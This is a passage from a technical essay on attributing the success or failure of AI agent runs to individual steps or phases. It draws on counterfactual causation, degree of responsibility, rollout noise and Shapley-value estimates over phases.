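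Sometimes two causes are each sufficient for an outcome, but one of them clearly produced it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it was the cause. Halpern's solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown.

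If an agent reads the documentation and corrects the units, but a later plot would have revealed the mistake anyway, deleting the reading leaves the outcome unchanged. As in Suzy's case, the reading still solved the problem in this run. To show that it did, an analyst also has to keep the later plot from revealing the mistake. Macar and colleagues blocked a similar backup when they deleted an idea from a model's reasoning each time it returned.

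Changes in the chance of success don't always identify the cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of drastic surgery that lowers a patient's very high risk of a heart attack but causes one. Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle will shatter but doesn't cause it to. A win-probability curve can likewise fall at a step that led to success, or rise at one that contributed nothing.

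Another approach is to grade responsibility. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an event's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 election the degree is 1/6, because five other votes would have to change first. If we treat a 0.8 chance as success and 0.2 as failure, each bug fix has a degree of 1 and each check has a degree of 1/2. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two versions of the task. But it doesn't divide the outcome into shares, since the degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

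### How many steps can be decisive?

A run can have two decisive steps or none, although the phrase "the decisive step" implies exactly one. Suppose a step is decisive if changing it alters the chance of success by at least 0.5. In the example with two bugs, the strong agent's successful run has two decisive steps, while the weak agent's failed run has none because fixing either bug alone would not have rescued it. In the example with two chances to notice, the successful run has none and the failed run has two.

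The Who&When definition selects the earliest step that qualifies. Choosing the earliest is only a convention, and it gives no answer if no step qualifies. When no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the correction that reduces failure the most. This still wouldn't identify a step in the failed run with two bugs, because correcting either bug alone doesn't reduce failure.

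The first thing to go wrong may also not be what caused the failure. In one Who&When log, a human annotator blamed step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't get the documents it needed. *AgentRx* (2026) places the cause later, because the team's coordinator switched to another tool and the work continued.

Reviewers may also compare the same step with different alternatives. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, a reviewer who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames a different step from one who thinks they could reasonably start by writing code. The paper therefore keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by how many experts chose each. Some of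 the disagreement is probably error, but requiring a single label would hide the rest.

Some philosophers treat the alternative to a cause as part of the causal claim. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and has an allergic reaction. Stealing the cake made her ill if the alternative was leaving empty-handed, but not if the alternative was paying for it. Similarly, a claim that step 40 was decisive is incomplete until the analyst says what the agent would have done instead, who would have continued the run, and which other steps would have stayed the same.

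### A few large gains or many small ones

Even without interaction or redundancy among steps, an edge may have no decisive step because it consists of many small gains. Suppose each of 100 steps raises the chance of success by 0.003, taking it from 0.35 to 0.65. With 200 rollouts at each point, the standard error of the difference between neighboring points is about 0.05, nearly 17 times the true gain from a step. Noise alone will typically make the largest of the 100 measured gains around 0.12, so an analyst looking for the biggest jump will find a step that seems important. Reducing the standard error to half the true gain would take about 222,000 rollouts at each point. The total gain of 0.30 is much easier to detect, since with 200 rollouts at each end of the run it is about six standard errors.

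If three steps each added 0.10 instead, the total would be the same, but 200 rollouts at each point would be enough for each gain to equal two standard errors. Keren's chess games were closer to this pattern, since one well-chosen move closed 30% of the gap. Professional Go openings, where players lose a little on most moves, were closer to the first pattern.

Small gains can interact too. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and the strong agent gets each one right 99% of the time and the weak agent 98%. The strong agent completes the task 36.6% of the time and the weak agent 13.3%, a gap of 23.3 percentage points. Reducing the strong agent's reliability to 98% at one step lowers its success rate by 0.37 points, which sums to 37 points over all 100 steps. Raising the weak agent's reliability to 99% at one step increases its success rate by 0.135 points, which sums to 13.5.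 Neither sum matches the gap, even though all the steps are alike.

Whether an edge looks concentrated also depends on the agent used for comparison. The 13-step run that Li and colleagues analyzed came from a small grid game in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the comparison agent moved at random, credit was spread almost evenly across the steps, because every step had to be right. When the comparison agent always headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the comparison agent would have got wrong.

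### When phases or kinds of step give a stable answer

An analyst who can't divide the credit among single steps may still be able to divide it among phases. Noise matters less for longer phases, because the error in a phase's gain depends only on the estimates at its two ends, while the gain grows with the number of steps. For the run with 100 gains of 0.003, the table shows how many rollouts would make each phase's gain equal to two standard errors.

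| Steps per phase | Gain per phase | Rollouts at each boundary | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 222,000 | 22 million |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2,200 | 24,000 |
| 25 | 0.075 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90 | 270 |

Grouping steps into phases also helps with interaction and redundancy, provided the steps involved fall in the same phase. If both bug fixes are in one phase, that phase is worth 0.6 whether we remove it from the strong agent's run or add it to the weak agent's, and the same is true of the two checks. If a phase boundary separates the two steps, the original problem remains.

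Analysts can test whether this condition holds by measuring the effect of both adding and removing each phase. If the two figures are about the same, the choice of method matters little. Two agents and four phases give only 16 combinations, so 3,200 rollouts would allow 200 for each and give estimates of all four Shapley values. The analyst still has to specify the weaker agent and carry out the handovers, after which a successor may copy its predecessor's habits.

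The handover experiments by Ganz and colleagues allow a two-phase version of this test. On coding tasks with the full history, adding Opus's later work to Haiku's runs closed 47% of the gap between the two models. When Haiku took over from Opus instead, the runs still closed 50% of the gap, so removing Opus's later work lost the other 50%, which is close to the 47% gained by adding it. On long web searches, adding Sol's later work to Luna's runs closed 96% of the gap, but removing it from Sol's own runs lost only 43%. Evidently, much of what Sol contributed late in a search could also come from its earlier work. The comparison is approximate because the handovers in the two directions didn't come at exactly the same points.

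Grouping steps by kind, such as planning or checking, can work similarly. If the analyst replaces all of an agent's checks at once, the two chances to notice the wrong units count together and are worth 0.6 by either test. Pooling many runs also reduces the noise. The result will be stable if the analyst defines the kinds in advance, if most of the redundancy and interaction is within kinds rather than between them, and if each kind has a similar effect from task to task. The last condition may often fail, since *SkillShapley* reports that the critical steps depend on the task. If checking matters most in data analysis and planning matters most in software repair, an average over both may not describe either. The analyst would then need separate figures for each type of task.
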